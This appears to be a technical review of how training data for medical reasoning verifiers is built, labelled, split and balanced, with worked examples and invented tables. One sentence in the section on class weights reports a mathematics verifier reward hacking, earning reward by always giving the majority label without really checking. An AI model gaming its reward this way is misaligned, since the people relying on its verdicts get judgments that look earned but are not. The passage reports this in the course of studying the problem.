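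A model's list of its own edits isn't always accurate, so a program compares the original and corrupted texts. If the list includes only step 5 but step 8 has also changed, the program marks both as errors. If a listed step is unchanged, the program removes its mark. If a step was deleted, the error label goes on the step that proceeds without the missing check. Physicians then reviewed the pairs. The final dataset has one correct and one corrupted trace for each of 6,870 training questions and 6,500 test questions.

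In one test example, the correct diagnosis is immature teratoma, a type of tumour. Step 5 of the corrupted trace reports a result for AFP, a protein that some tumours release into the blood, but the case includes no such result. The invented result reappears in steps 8 and 9, yet the trace still selects immature teratoma. Sorting traces by their final answers would therefore place this one with the correct traces. The dataset records that step 5 is wrong and that the error is an invented finding.

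### How planted errors compare with natural ones

| | Sampling | Tree search | Planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the error | The generator | The generator | A model told to make it |
| Control over error type | None | None | High |
| Location of the error | Unknown without step labels | Suggested by a fall in value | Known from the edit |
| Errors available from a strong generator | Few | Few | As many as needed |

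Being able to choose which errors to plant matters most for rare but dangerous mistakes. For example, a generator might seldom omit a question about kidney function, so a sampled dataset would contain few examples of that error, whereas planting it deliberately can supply thousands.

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes generators make. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having physicians annotate natural errors to test whether success on planted errors predicts success on natural ones. Their corrupted traces average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong, and the dataset's counts imply about three error types per trace. Some error types rarely appear alone. Only nine of the 1,487 training traces with a contradiction have no other type of error. Training on these traces therefore gives a verifier few examples of a single false claim in otherwise sound reasoning.

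An edited step may also not be a hallucination. A step that recommends a redundant scan can be medically true, so a verifier trained on such examples learns to flag inefficiency along with hallucination. In one published example of a contradiction, the patient is a 52-year-old woman with a brain haemorrhage, and the edited step says that cerebral amyloid angiopathy, a blood-vessel disease, is unlikely because it typically appears after 60. That seems reasonable, and it doesn't obviously contradict anything else in the trace. In another published example, two steps of the supposedly correct trace consist only of the words "Standard processing applied".

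Editing can leave clues in the wording too. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the word frequencies of single steps, without the question or the rest of the trace. It separated correct from erroneous steps with an AUROC of 0.75, even though the steps were matched for length and position. Part of this performance is legitimate, because some false claims are recognisable on their own, but a classifier that only counts words can't check whether a finding appears in the case.

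A related worry is that a verifier might only learn to tell edited machine text from unedited machine text. Zheng and colleagues' trained verifier found 81% of the erroneous steps in expert-written traces and 69% in generated ones, so the generated traces were not easier. This is somewhat reassuring, but the errors in expert-written traces may have been easier to find because sentences edited by a language model stood out from the expert's style. The two groups also contain different kinds of questions.

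### Matched responses that differ in one place

*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled way to plant errors. MedGuard is a guardrail, a model that judges whether a medical AI system's response is safe. It covers legal and ethical problems as well as false claims, and it judges whole responses, which need not be step-by-step traces. To train it to detect hallucinations, the team built pairs of responses to the same question, with the same patient details and evidence. Most of the text in the two responses is identical, but the unsafe one contains a single local error that someone can check, such as an invented piece of evidence or a misread test result.

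The team then separated the pairs into individual training examples. In use, the guardrail will receive a single response without a correct version, so it has to learn to compare the response with the evidence. The pairing still helps because the correct and incorrect responses in each pair have nearly the same length, topic and style, so the guardrail can't use these to predict the label.

Prescriptions allow an even simpler design. Li and colleagues wrote 10,000 scenarios about drug interactions, each with one consultation and two candidate drugs for the same condition, only one of which is known to interact with something the patient already takes. Both examples in a scenario use the same consultation word for word, so a model that reads only the consultation can do no better than chance.

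A verifier can also learn to predict errors from their position. In an audit of 1,339 unsafe texts with known errors, 82.3% of the errors were in the final third, so a model trained on those texts could do fairly well by flagging the endings. Li and colleagues therefore placed their synthetic errors at varied positions, and included texts with several errors and texts with an omission. Errors come earlier in MedPRMBench, where the first is at step 3.2 on average, about a third of the way through. A verifier that learned where errors usually fall in either the audited texts or MedPRMBench would check the wrong part of the text in the other.

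### Splitting the data by question

Researchers have to test a verifier on traces it did not see in training, but splitting the traces at random isn't enough when each question has several. Suppose 12 of the 16 traces for the bladder infection question go into the training set and the other four into the test set. The verifier can learn from the 12 that cefalexin is the right answer, then flag any test trace that ends in another drug. It would get a high score without checking any reasoning, and this shortcut would not help it on a new question. Tree search makes the problem worse because its traces share whole steps word for word.

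All traces for one question belong on the same side of the split, as do a correct trace and its corrupted version, and different wordings of one case. Li and colleagues kept matched pairs together and, for multimodal cases, grouped examples by image.

Questions can also recur across datasets. To deal with this, Zheng and colleagues largely followed the original datasets' splits and never moved a training question from MedQA or MedMCQA into their test set. They then standardised the text of all questions, looked for matches between training and test, and removed nine training questions. This kind of matching can miss paraphrases, and MedXpertQA, one of their sources, consists largely of questions that models have rephrased. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates as well as exact copies from their error-localisation data.

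Separating training questions from test questions prevents overlap only for a verifier trained on that dataset. When the test set was too small, Zheng and colleagues added training questions from sources other than MedQA and MedMCQA, and another team's verifier might already have been trained on some of them. The original training data of the language model a verifier is built on may also include exam questions and their answers. Li and colleagues say that no full audit of overlap with the training data of all the models they tested is available.

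### Learning from a weak generator

Small generators take little compute to run and make many mistakes, so they are convenient sources of incorrect traces. But the verifier may eventually have to check a much stronger model, whose mistakes are likely to be different. A small model may recommend doxycycline in pregnancy, which doctors avoid. A strong model is unlikely to make that mistake, and its remaining errors are more likely to involve an obscure exception or a missed detail of the case, in a trace that otherwise reads like a correct answer. Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors persist as models grow is consistent with this difference. A verifier trained on crude mistakes could learn to accept any trace that sounds competent.

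There is little direct evidence on how much this matters in medicine. Yun and colleagues report that Med-PRM improved the answers of other medical models, including Meerkat and UltraMedical, so a verifier can work with more than one generator. But those models also have about 8 billion parameters and are not much stronger than general models of the same size.

Zheng and colleagues tested the released Med-PRM verifier on their own corrupted traces, which came from experts and much stronger models. It flagged 84% of the erroneous steps, but also 60% of the correct ones. The change of source may have contributed to these false alarms, but other conditions changed too. The errors were inserted deliberately, the traces averaged 9.1 steps compared with three to nine in Med-PRM's training data, and the test left out the retrieved documents that Med-PRM normally receives with each trace. A cleaner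 test would use unaltered traces from a weak and a strong generator on the same questions, with the same people labelling both.

Strong models make few mistakes, so researchers can plant errors in their correct traces. The verifier then trains on text in the strong model's style, but still not on the errors that model would make by itself. To collect those, researchers have to sample the strong model many times on questions hard enough for it to fail, and then find the faulty steps.

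## Labelling traces and steps as right or wrong

After collecting traces, researchers must label each trace, or each step in it, as right or wrong. Physicians can do this, but they would have to read thousands of traces, so most teams get the labels from the answer key or a language model. These methods can give the same step different labels, and a verifier learns to reproduce whichever labels it is trained on.

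### Labels from the answer key

The cheapest method is to compare the final answer with the exam's answer key and label the trace 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

A 0 is usually fair for a whole trace. If the answer key is right, reasoning that ends at another answer must have gone wrong somewhere. But when researchers copy the 0 to every step, they mislabel any sound steps. In the earlier trace that ended at trimethoprim, the first two steps were sound, so copied labels would teach a verifier that it is a mistake to say a bladder infection needs treatment in pregnancy.

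A label of 1 is less reliable, even for the whole trace, because a trace can contain a false step and still reach the right answer. The trace that rejected trimethoprim over hearing damage, for example, gets a 1. Zheng and colleagues report that physicians judged the reasoning wrong in 5.3% of the generated traces in MedPRMBench, all of which ended at the keyed answer. Strong models wrote those traces, so the share could well be higher for a weak generator.

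Developers use the answer key in the same way to choose training examples for generators. To train Med-Gemini, Google had a model write reasoning for exam questions and discarded the traces that led to wrong answers (*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, 2024). Any false claims in the remaining traces would have entered the training data.

### Labels from rollouts

Rollouts provide a label for each step without anyone having to read it. Researchers cut the trace off after the step, have a generator finish it several times, and check how many of these continuations reach the keyed answer. Yun and colleagues describe two versions, both borrowed from work on mathematics. If N rollouts from a step end in the answers a₁ to a_N, and the keyed answer is a*, then:

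- hard label = 1 if at least one of the answers equals a*, and 0 if none does
- soft label = (number of answers equal to a*) / N

"Hard" here means all-or-nothing. The table shows invented results for a trace on the bladder infection question, with eight rollouts per step.

| Step | Sound? | Rollouts that reach cefalexin | Copied key label | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The infection needs treatment in pregnancy | Yes | 5 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
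| 2. Ciprofloxacin and doxycycline are best avoided | Yes | 4 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3. Trimethoprim is safe throughout pregnancy | No | 1 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 4. The answer is trimethoprim | No | None, as the trace has ended | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label falls sharply at step 3, where the error is. The hard label misses it because one rollout happened to recover.

Both labels depend on the step itself and on how well the generator handles the rest of the question. Suppose the generator consistently treats trimethoprim as safe in the first trimester. Step 1 is still sound, but all eight rollouts end at trimethoprim, so the step's hard and soft labels are both 0. A sound step can also get these labels by chance. If each rollout has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, all eight will fail 43% of the time.

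Multiple-choice questions also cause the opposite mistake. If a false step leaves the generator guessing at random among four options, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight rollouts will reach the right answer, which gives the step a hard label of 1. Its soft label would average 0.25, which is more informative, but a sound step on a difficult question could easily get the same score.

Soft labels also did better in practice. Yun and colleagues trained verifiers on each kind of label and used them to choose among 64 traces per question on seven benchmarks. With traces from Llama 3.1 8B, the average accuracy was 69.0% for soft labels and 67.5% for hard ones, and the gap was about the same for two other generators. For two of the three generators, though, the soft-label verifier did worse than self-consistency, which takes the most common answer and needs no verifier.

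### A label that looks in both directions

Jiang and colleagues objected that rollout labels only look forward. A wrong step can still lead to the right answer if the steps before it were good enough, and the label then hides the error. Their two-sided label compares a step's value in the tree search with the values of the steps before and after it. Writing vᵢ for the value of step i, the label yᵢ is:

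- yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ − β · max(0, vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₊₁)⌉ if vᵢ is lower than vᵢ₋₁
- yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ⌉ otherwise

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and β sets the size of the penalty. The team chose β = 1 after trying several values. A step that doesn't lower the value therefore counts as right unless its value is 0. If a step does lower the value, its label depends on whether the next step recovers the loss.

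| Values before, at and after the step | Calculation | Label for the middle step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.3, which rounds up to 0 | Wrong |
| 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, which rounds up to 1 | Right |

An ordinary hard label would be 1 in both cases, because a value of 0.3 means that some rollouts succeeded.

The rule is fairly lenient. With β at 1, a step that lowers the value but keeps it above zero is marked wrong only if its value plus the next value is no more than the previous value. With values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the middle step is marked right even though the generator's chances keep falling.

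Jiang and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling valid reflection as wrong, where the generator produces a bad idea and then drops it. But the bad idea may be a false medical claim, and a step that makes such a claim is false even if the next step corrects it. The label also doesn't reflect falsehoods that leave the value unchanged, such as the one about hearing damage.

To test the label, the team trained verifiers on different labels and had each choose the best of 32 traces. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

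| Label used to train the verifier | MedQA | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard, one-sided | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Hard, two-sided | 66.8 | 70.9 |
| Two-sided, computed from soft values | 73.0 | 73.1 |

This is good evidence that the label helps a verifier choose answers, but only indirect evidence that the verifier finds false steps behind right answers, which was the purpose of the design. The advantage may also depend on the setting. When Yun and colleagues used Jiang and colleagues' verifier to choose among their own 64 Llama traces, it averaged 68.8%, about the same as their soft-label verifier. But the two verifiers were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

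### A language model with documents and the correct answer

Yun and colleagues' own method, Med-PRM, does without rollouts. A large language model reads each step and judges it directly, in three stages:

1. A search system takes the question and a correct trace as its query and retrieves 100 passages from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, a clinical reference called StatPearls, and texts on rare diseases.
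2. A second model ranks the 400 passages and keeps the best 32.
3. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the passages, the question, the correct answer and the trace, and marks every step 0 or 1.

Like Chen and colleagues' answer checker, the judge needs the correct answer, so it can label training data but can't replace a verifier. Its labels don't depend on whether a small generator can finish the question.

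One of the team's examples, from the MedQA training set, is a patient with suspected Graves' disease, an autoimmune condition that makes the thyroid overactive and can affect the eyes. The first two steps of the trace correctly connect the patient's bulging eyes with the thyroid. Step 5 then wrongly blames the eye symptoms on an overactive sympathetic nervous system, which produces the "fight or flight" response. Double vision and eye pain in Graves' disease come from an autoimmune attack on the tissue around the eye, a distinction that appeared in a retrieved passage. The trace ends at the wrong answer option.

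The answer key gave the whole trace a 0. Rollout labelling gave steps 1 and 2 low scores because continuations from those steps rarely reached the right answer. The judge gave steps 1 and 2 a 1 and steps 5 and 6 a 0, as the human experts did.

For a broader check, Yun and colleagues compared the labels with expert marks on 180 steps from 30 traces. The traces covered three easy questions and three hard ones, which Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly less than 10% of the time. Two senior medical students marked every step independently, and a physician with four years of clinical experience reviewed all their marks and settled disagreements. The table gives the correlation between the labels and the experts' marks, where 1 would be perfect.

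| Source of the labels | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with documents | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Soft rollout label | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Hard rollout label | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The large gap on hard questions is expected, because the team picked questions that a small generator nearly always fails, and rollouts from such a generator are weak evidence of whether a step is sound. But the sample is very small. Each group has only three questions, so one unusual question could change the figures a good deal, and steps in the same trace depend on each other. The result is much stronger evidence against using rollouts on hard questions than for any particular level of judge accuracy.

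Giving the judge documents accounts for only part of the improvement. Verifiers trained on labels from a judge without documents chose answers better than those trained on rollout labels, and giving the judge documents improved them further. A capable model that has the correct answer can apparently spot many bad steps from its own knowledge.

The judge's instructions may cause labelling mistakes. They introduce the traces as "wrong solutions", which could lead the judge to find errors in sound steps. They also require the judge to give a 0 to any explanation that doesn't match the supplied correct answer, so a mistake in the answer key can cause wrong step labels.

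Retrieved documents can also mislead a judge, as in a training example published with Med-Gemini. A young woman bruises easily and has heavy periods, and her PTT, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, is 43 seconds. The trace describes this as prolonged and correctly diagnoses von Willebrand disease, an inherited bleeding disorder. But the supplied search result lists a normal range of 60 to 70 seconds for the PTT and 30 to 40 seconds for a more sensitive version, the activated PTT. In exam questions, "PTT" commonly means the activated test, so 43 seconds is prolonged. A judge that took the passage literally would use the 60 to 70 second range and mark the step as false.

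Teams also disagree on what makes a step wrong. Yun and colleagues' experts gave a 0 to every step that relied on an earlier critical error, even if it followed logically from that error. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* judges each step separately. A trace with a single false claim in step 2 could therefore have five wrong steps under the first rule but only one under the second, and a verifier trained on labels from the first would appear to raise false alarms when tested on labels from the second.

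### Physician review

For MedPRMBench, the largest expert effort so far, Zheng and colleagues recruited 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals. For each record, one physician judged the supposedly correct reasoning and the proposed error labels, and a different physician then checked the result in nearly every case. The checkers corrected 17% of the records.

The physicians objected to the reference reasoning in 17.7% of the records where experts had written it and 5.3% of those where models had. The expert-written traces all came from a single dataset of case reports, so this isn't a fair comparison of people and models. Still, a team that assumed expert reasoning was always correct would have mislabelled a fair number of steps.

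Physicians also disagree with each other. For 1,000 of the expert-written cases, two physicians independently labelled the corrupted trace, and they agreed on 84.7% of its steps. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.69 implies that c was about 0.51, and it means that the physicians' agreement was a little over two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

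Both physicians saw the same proposed labels, and the analysis kept any label that a physician accepted. They would probably have agreed less if they had started from unmarked traces. Some of a verifier's apparent mistakes on this dataset will therefore be steps on which physicians disagree.

The team kept a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped the other 1,600 of about 15,000 cases. This protects the dataset from one reviewer's unusual opinions. But it may also remove examples of errors that a physician can see and language models can't, which is where a verifier would be most useful.

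Zheng and colleagues measured what the review added by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same 6,870 questions, three times with the review and three times without it.

| | With physician review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error recall on steps | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Correct traces with at least one false alarm | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Correct steps accepted in corrupted traces | 94.3% | 96.3% |

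When trained on labels that physicians had not reviewed, the verifier missed more errors and flagged more fully correct traces. Its AUROC on corrupted traces fell by only 0.8 percentage points, so it ranked the steps almost as well, and some of the lost recall probably comes from scores shifting relative to the fixed threshold of 0.5. Review may also have helped partly because physicians had reviewed the test set too, so a verifier trained on reviewed labels could learn what these reviewers tend to count as an error.

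### Mistakes in the answer keys

Labels from the key, from rollouts and from the two-sided formula all depend on the key being right, and sometimes it isn't. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from the MedExQA dataset, a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The correct answer is the fifth, but the key listed the ninth. A trace with accurate anatomy would get a 0, and one that invented a role in chewing for the ninth nerve would get a 1.

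Other questions have lost something that the answer depends on. Liu, Liu and Wright, in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (2026), examined every MedQA test question that OpenAI's o1 model got wrong. There were 63, out of 1,273. The team looked each one up in the commercial question bank it originally came from and found three groups:

- 14 questions needed a figure that MedQA leaves out.
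- 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them.
- 37 were real mistakes by the model.

41% of the apparent errors were problems with the questions. In one ambiguous question, a three-month-old baby has a heart murmur and trouble feeding, and the correct answer is listed as a deletion on chromosome 22. The question bank later added that the baby's muscles go into spasm during a blood pressure reading, a classic sign of that condition. Without this detail, a trace that argued for the mother's alcohol consumption as the cause could be reasonable and still get a 0.

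Flawed questions damage the labels more as generators improve. If the 26 questions are the only flawed ones, they make up 41% of the wrong answers from a generator that is right 95% of the time. A generator with 70% accuracy would make about 380 mistakes, and the 26 questions would account for at most 7% of them. Researchers collecting a strong model's natural errors would therefore include many traces that may contain no error.

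The true number of flawed questions is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues didn't check the 1,210 questions that o1 answered correctly, and some of those may lack a figure too. One of the flawed questions they found asks for the cause of a patient's symptoms and refers to a missing graph of pressure and volume in the heart. A model has to guess or invent what the graph shows, and if it happens to choose the keyed option, its trace gets a 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their study couldn't capture such cases, where bad reasoning reaches a right answer. They also didn't audit MedMCQA or PubMedQA, neither of which comes from a maintained question bank.

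Clinicians had already re-examined MedQA before this audit. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, US primary care physicians relabelled the test set to find questions with missing information, wrong keys or more than one defensible answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had clinicians answer 319 MedQA questions, and for 97 of them (30%) neither of the two clinicians chose the keyed answer. The rate should not be applied to MedQA as a whole, because the team deliberately chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4, which had missed 80% of them, and selecting for difficulty also selects for wrong keys. Some of the disagreements must also be the clinicians' own mistakes.

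The clinicians' judgments also depended partly on what they were told about the model. Before the last 170 questions, *FindTheFlaws* told them that the model usually did badly on this question set. Agreement with the model then fell from 58% to 46% in one of the two sets of reviews, but hardly changed in the other. Telling annotators which traces ended in wrong answers could affect their step labels in the same way.

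Some bad questions are easy to find. Physicians who reviewed questions for Warner and colleagues found one about the correct blade angle for cleaning teeth whose four options were just the letters A, B, C and D. They also found a MedQA question that depends on a missing electrocardiogram. Subtler flaws are harder to catch automatically. Liu and colleagues found that o1 and o3-mini flagged none of the 26 flawed questions, and the later GPT-5.2 flagged only six.

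An answer key may also be wrong when models agree with each other but not with the key. *From Small to Large* lists 107 questions that all twelve models it tested got wrong. In one, the models all chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the keyed answer is to check the pulse. In another, a typing error garbled the keyed option, leaving no correct choice. The study recommends reviewing these questions but doesn't call them errors, because no clinician had checked them.

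That caution matters when training a verifier. If many models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, or the models may have learned the same false information. In the second case, they produce the confidently wrong answers that a verifier most needs to be trained on, so automatically dropping every such question would remove some of the best training examples along with the bad labels. Someone with medical knowledge has to check each question to determine whether the key is wrong.

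## Label balance in training and error rates in use

A verifier's scores depend on the proportion of wrong traces in its training set as well as on the accuracy of the labels. Sampled traces are mostly right, so researchers usually discard some of the right ones to balance the training set. The balanced set then has a far higher proportion of wrong traces than the verifier is likely to be given in use. As a result, the verifier overestimates the chance that a trace is wrong, and many of its flags are false alarms.

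### Why sampled traces are unbalanced

If a trace counts as right when its final answer matches the key, the share of right traces roughly equals the generator's accuracy. Yun and colleagues sampled 64 traces from Llama 3.1 8B for each MedQA test question, and 68.8% reached the keyed answer.

The mistakes cluster on hard questions. Here is an invented set of 100 questions with 16 traces each, 70% of them right.

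| How the generator does | Questions | Traces per question | Right traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 50 | 16 right, 0 wrong | 800 | 0 |
| Usually right | 20 | 13 right, 3 wrong | 260 | 60 |
| Usually wrong | 15 | 4 right, 12 wrong | 60 | 180 |
| Always wrong | 15 | 0 right, 16 wrong | 0 | 240 |
| Total | 100 | | 1,120 | 480 |

Half of the questions have no wrong traces, and half of the wrong traces come from 15 questions that the generator never gets right.

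Most steps can be correct even when most traces are wrong. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, counted the labels in PRM800K, a mathematics dataset that Lightman and colleagues paid people to label. They found that only 14.2% of the traces are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are. A single bad step makes a trace wrong, and the steps before it are usually sound.

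### What a verifier can learn from the imbalance

A verifier can learn to pass every trace. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to the true label. If a verifier can't distinguish right traces from wrong ones, it gets the lowest average loss by giving every trace a score equal to the share of right traces, here 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, it never flags anything, and its accuracy is 70%.

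The imbalance also affects a verifier that has learned something useful. Suppose a certain kind of claim is twice as common in wrong traces as in right ones. In a balanced set, a trace with this claim has a one in three chance of being right, so the verifier should score it 0.33 and flag it. In a set where 70% of traces are right, the verifier should score the same trace 0.54 and pass it.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute a bias toward accepting steps in mathematics verifiers to this combination of unbalanced steps and cross-entropy. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of wrong ones. However, GenPRM-7B accepted just 52% of correct steps and caught 74% of wrong ones, so the verifier's design or other features of its training must matter too.

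Zheng and colleagues tested the extreme case of label imbalance in medicine by training a verifier only on MedPRMBench's correct traces. It passed every step in the test set, so it raised no false alarms and had an error recall of zero. They treat this as a sanity check, since a model trained without any "wrong" labels has not learned to assign one.

A verifier can also learn to score the difficulty of the question instead of the quality of the trace. Given the generator's success rate on each question, a verifier that ignored the reasoning could pass all the traces in the first two rows of the table and flag all those in the next two. It would have an accuracy of 92.5%, an error recall of 87.5% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%. It would do worse on new questions, where it would have to estimate the difficulty, but a rare disease or an unusually long case could be a good indicator of difficulty.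 Like a probe given only the question, it would still be useless for choosing between two traces for the same question.

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, identified this problem while training a verifier for competition mathematics. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and discarded problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because these could teach the verifier to lean towards accepting solutions to easy problems and rejecting solutions to hard ones. Without this filter, accuracy on 30 test problems was lower, and the gap grew as training continued. This is consistent with the difficulty shortcut but doesn't prove it, because the filter also changed the size and overall balance of the training set. A more direct test would check whether the verifier trained without the filter gave similar scores to right and wrong solutions of the same problem.

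### Balancing rules

For Med-PRM, Yun and colleagues capped the number of correct traces for each question at the number of incorrect traces or two, whichever was greater.

| Sampled | Kept |
|---|---|
| 13 right, 3 wrong | 3 right, 3 wrong |
| 16 right, 0 wrong | 2 right, 0 wrong |
| 4 right, 12 wrong | 4 right, 12 wrong |

The allowance of two keeps easy questions in the data. The cap never removes wrong traces, so a question with 4 right and 12 wrong traces stays unbalanced.

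MedS3 discards questions whose traces all end in right answers or all end in wrong ones, a rule Jiang and colleagues adopted to avoid "extreme value bias". Each remaining question has at least one trace of each kind, but not necessarily equal numbers.

A third approach balances the dataset as a whole. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Med-TIV, a verifier that can search medical texts while it checks a trace. They trained it in two rounds, each with 20,000 traces from the Med-PRM dataset, half of them right and half wrong. (They also filtered out traces during training that were too easy or too hard for the verifier.)

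The next table applies these rules to the 1,600 invented traces. The last column gives the best accuracy a verifier could get using only the question and the rate at which each kind of question leads to a wrong trace in the training set.

| Rule | Right traces kept | Wrong traces kept | Best accuracy from the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 1,120 | 480 | 93% |
| Even split of the whole set | 480 | 480 | 91% |
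| Cap on right traces (Med-PRM) | 220 | 480 | 83% |
| Drop questions with only one kind of trace (MedS3) | 320 | 240 | 79% |
| Equal numbers within each question | 120 | 120 | 50% |

An even split of labels across the whole set stops a verifier from doing well by passing every trace, but it barely weakens the difficulty shortcut. (Med-TIV's traces came from data that already had Med-PRM's cap, which in this example would lower the figure to about 80%.) Only having equal numbers of each label within each question removes the shortcut completely, and here that means discarding 85% of the traces.

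The cap also reverses the original imbalance in this example, leaving more than twice as many wrong traces as right ones. If something similar happened in the real data, it might help explain the released Med-PRM verifier's many false alarms on MedPRMBench, although the unfamiliar traces and missing documents could also explain them.

If a team drops the questions that the generator always gets wrong, it loses the ones on which the generator is most likely to be confidently wrong. It could keep them by getting correct traces from another generator. Zheng and colleagues did something similar for MedPRMBench, which includes questions that GPT-4o-mini failed in all eight attempts, paired with correct traces from experts or stronger models.

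Each question has one correct and one corrupted trace, so the question alone gives no clue to which is which. The steps are still unbalanced, because only about a third of those in a corrupted trace are wrong, or roughly a fifth of all steps in the dataset. The verifier trained on these pairs tends to accept steps. In corrupted traces, it accepted 95.2% of the correct steps and caught 75.7% of the wrong ones.

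### Weights, extra copies and thresholds

Researchers can also correct an imbalance without discarding data by using class weights, which make some training examples count more than others. *TIM-PRM* (2025) trains a verifier for mathematics problems with images, and gives a weight above 1 to every trace with at least one incorrect step to stop the verifier from always answering "Correct". If 70% of the traces are correct, a weight of 7/3 on the incorrect ones would make the two groups count equally. Up-sampling, which means training on extra copies of the incorrect traces, has much the same effect.

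Another option is to collect more errors. *PSPO* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate reasoning steps, most of which were correct, and added steps from other models such as Abel-7B to get more negative examples. Unlike duplicating existing errors, this adds new mistakes. But if most of the wrong steps come from one model and most of the right ones from another, a verifier may learn to tell the models' writing styles apart instead of detecting errors.

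Label balance can also matter in reinforcement learning, where a verifier writes out its judgment and receives a reward if the verdict is correct. When most examples have the same label, the verifier can earn most of the reward by always giving that label. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a mathematics verifier trained on unbalanced data engaged in reward hacking, meaning that it earned reward without properly doing the task. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem.

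*Athena* (2025) is one of the few works to vary the ratio of good to bad steps directly. In its training set of mathematics problems with images, 79% of the steps were good and 21% were bad. The verifier chose the best of eight answers to each question in the MathVista benchmark.

| Times each trace with an error appeared in training | Accuracy of the chosen answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% |
| 2 | 75.2% |
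| 5 | 75.2% |
| 10 | 74.9% |

The ratio hardly affected how well the verifiers chose among answers. All four beat self-consistency, which got 71.6%, and the differences between them are small enough to be noise. But choosing among answers is a poor test of balance. If extra copies lower the verifier's scores for all traces by a similar amount, the order of the eight answers stays the same, but the number below a fixed threshold could change a lot. This may also be why Lightman and colleagues could train their outcome reward model on uniformly sampled solutions, without rebalancing, and still use it to choose answers.

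For flagging, a developer can often change the threshold instead of rebalancing the training data. A threshold of 0.7 would flag the suspicious trace from the earlier example, which scored 0.54 on unbalanced data. This works if the verifier has learned to rank traces well. Changing the threshold doesn't help if the verifier gives every trace the same score or has learned only how difficult the question is.

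No published experiment appears to have systematically varied the proportion of wrong traces in medical training data. The closest is Zheng and colleagues' comparison of training with and without corrupted traces, which shows that a verifier needs some wrong traces but not how many. A more useful experiment would train the same model on a fixed number of traces, with 10%, 30% and 50% of them wrong, and report error recall and the false-alarm rate at several thresholds.

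### How often a flag is right

Precision, the share of flagged traces that are really wrong, follows from the error recall r, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate b:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table shows what happens to 10,000 traces if the verifier flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| Base rate | Wrong traces flagged | Right traces flagged | Precision | Wrong traces among those not flagged |
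|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 17% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.2% |

When half of the traces are wrong, about 94% of the verifier's flags are correct. When only 5% are wrong, more than half of its flags are false alarms, even though it is just as good at telling right traces from wrong ones. To restore 94% precision at the same recall, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%, one nineteenth of the original. Unflagged traces become more trustworthy as the base rate falls, mainly because fewer traces were wrong to begin with.

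The base rate can differ widely between generators even on the same exam. When Zheng and colleagues had models answer MedQA questions with only a letter, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 30% and GPT-5.4 on 8%. At those rates, the verifier in the table would have a precision of 87% with Llama and 58% with GPT-5.4. The share of hallucinated traces would be somewhat higher than the share of wrong answers, because some traces with false steps still reach the right answer. Test sets can also have unusual base rates. In CHECK's test set, three quarters of the answer options were false.

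Zheng and colleagues' own verifier gives a more realistic example. If a trace counts as flagged when any of its steps is flagged, their 8-billion-parameter model flagged 2.0% of the correct traces. It flagged at least 92.3% of the corrupted ones, since it caught the first wrong step in that share. This implies a precision of about 98% on the test set, where half of the traces are corrupted, and about 71% at a base rate of 5%. A 4-billion-parameter version had almost the same overall score on the benchmark, 86.4 against 86.6, but it flagged 6.0% of the correct traces. At a base rate of 5%, its precision would be at most 47%, even if it caught every corrupted trace. Natural errors may also be harder to catch, because most corrupted traces contain several wrong steps that the verifier could flag.

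These calculations assume that recall and the false-alarm rate don't change with the base rate, but they might. The 8-billion-parameter verifier flagged 4.8% of the correct steps in corrupted traces. If it had flagged steps in fully correct traces at the same rate and independently, about a third of those traces would have had a false alarm, but only 2.0% did. Its false alarms evidently cluster in traces that also contain a real error. Relying on a false-alarm rate measured only on corrupted traces would therefore greatly overstate how many correct traces the verifier flags in use.

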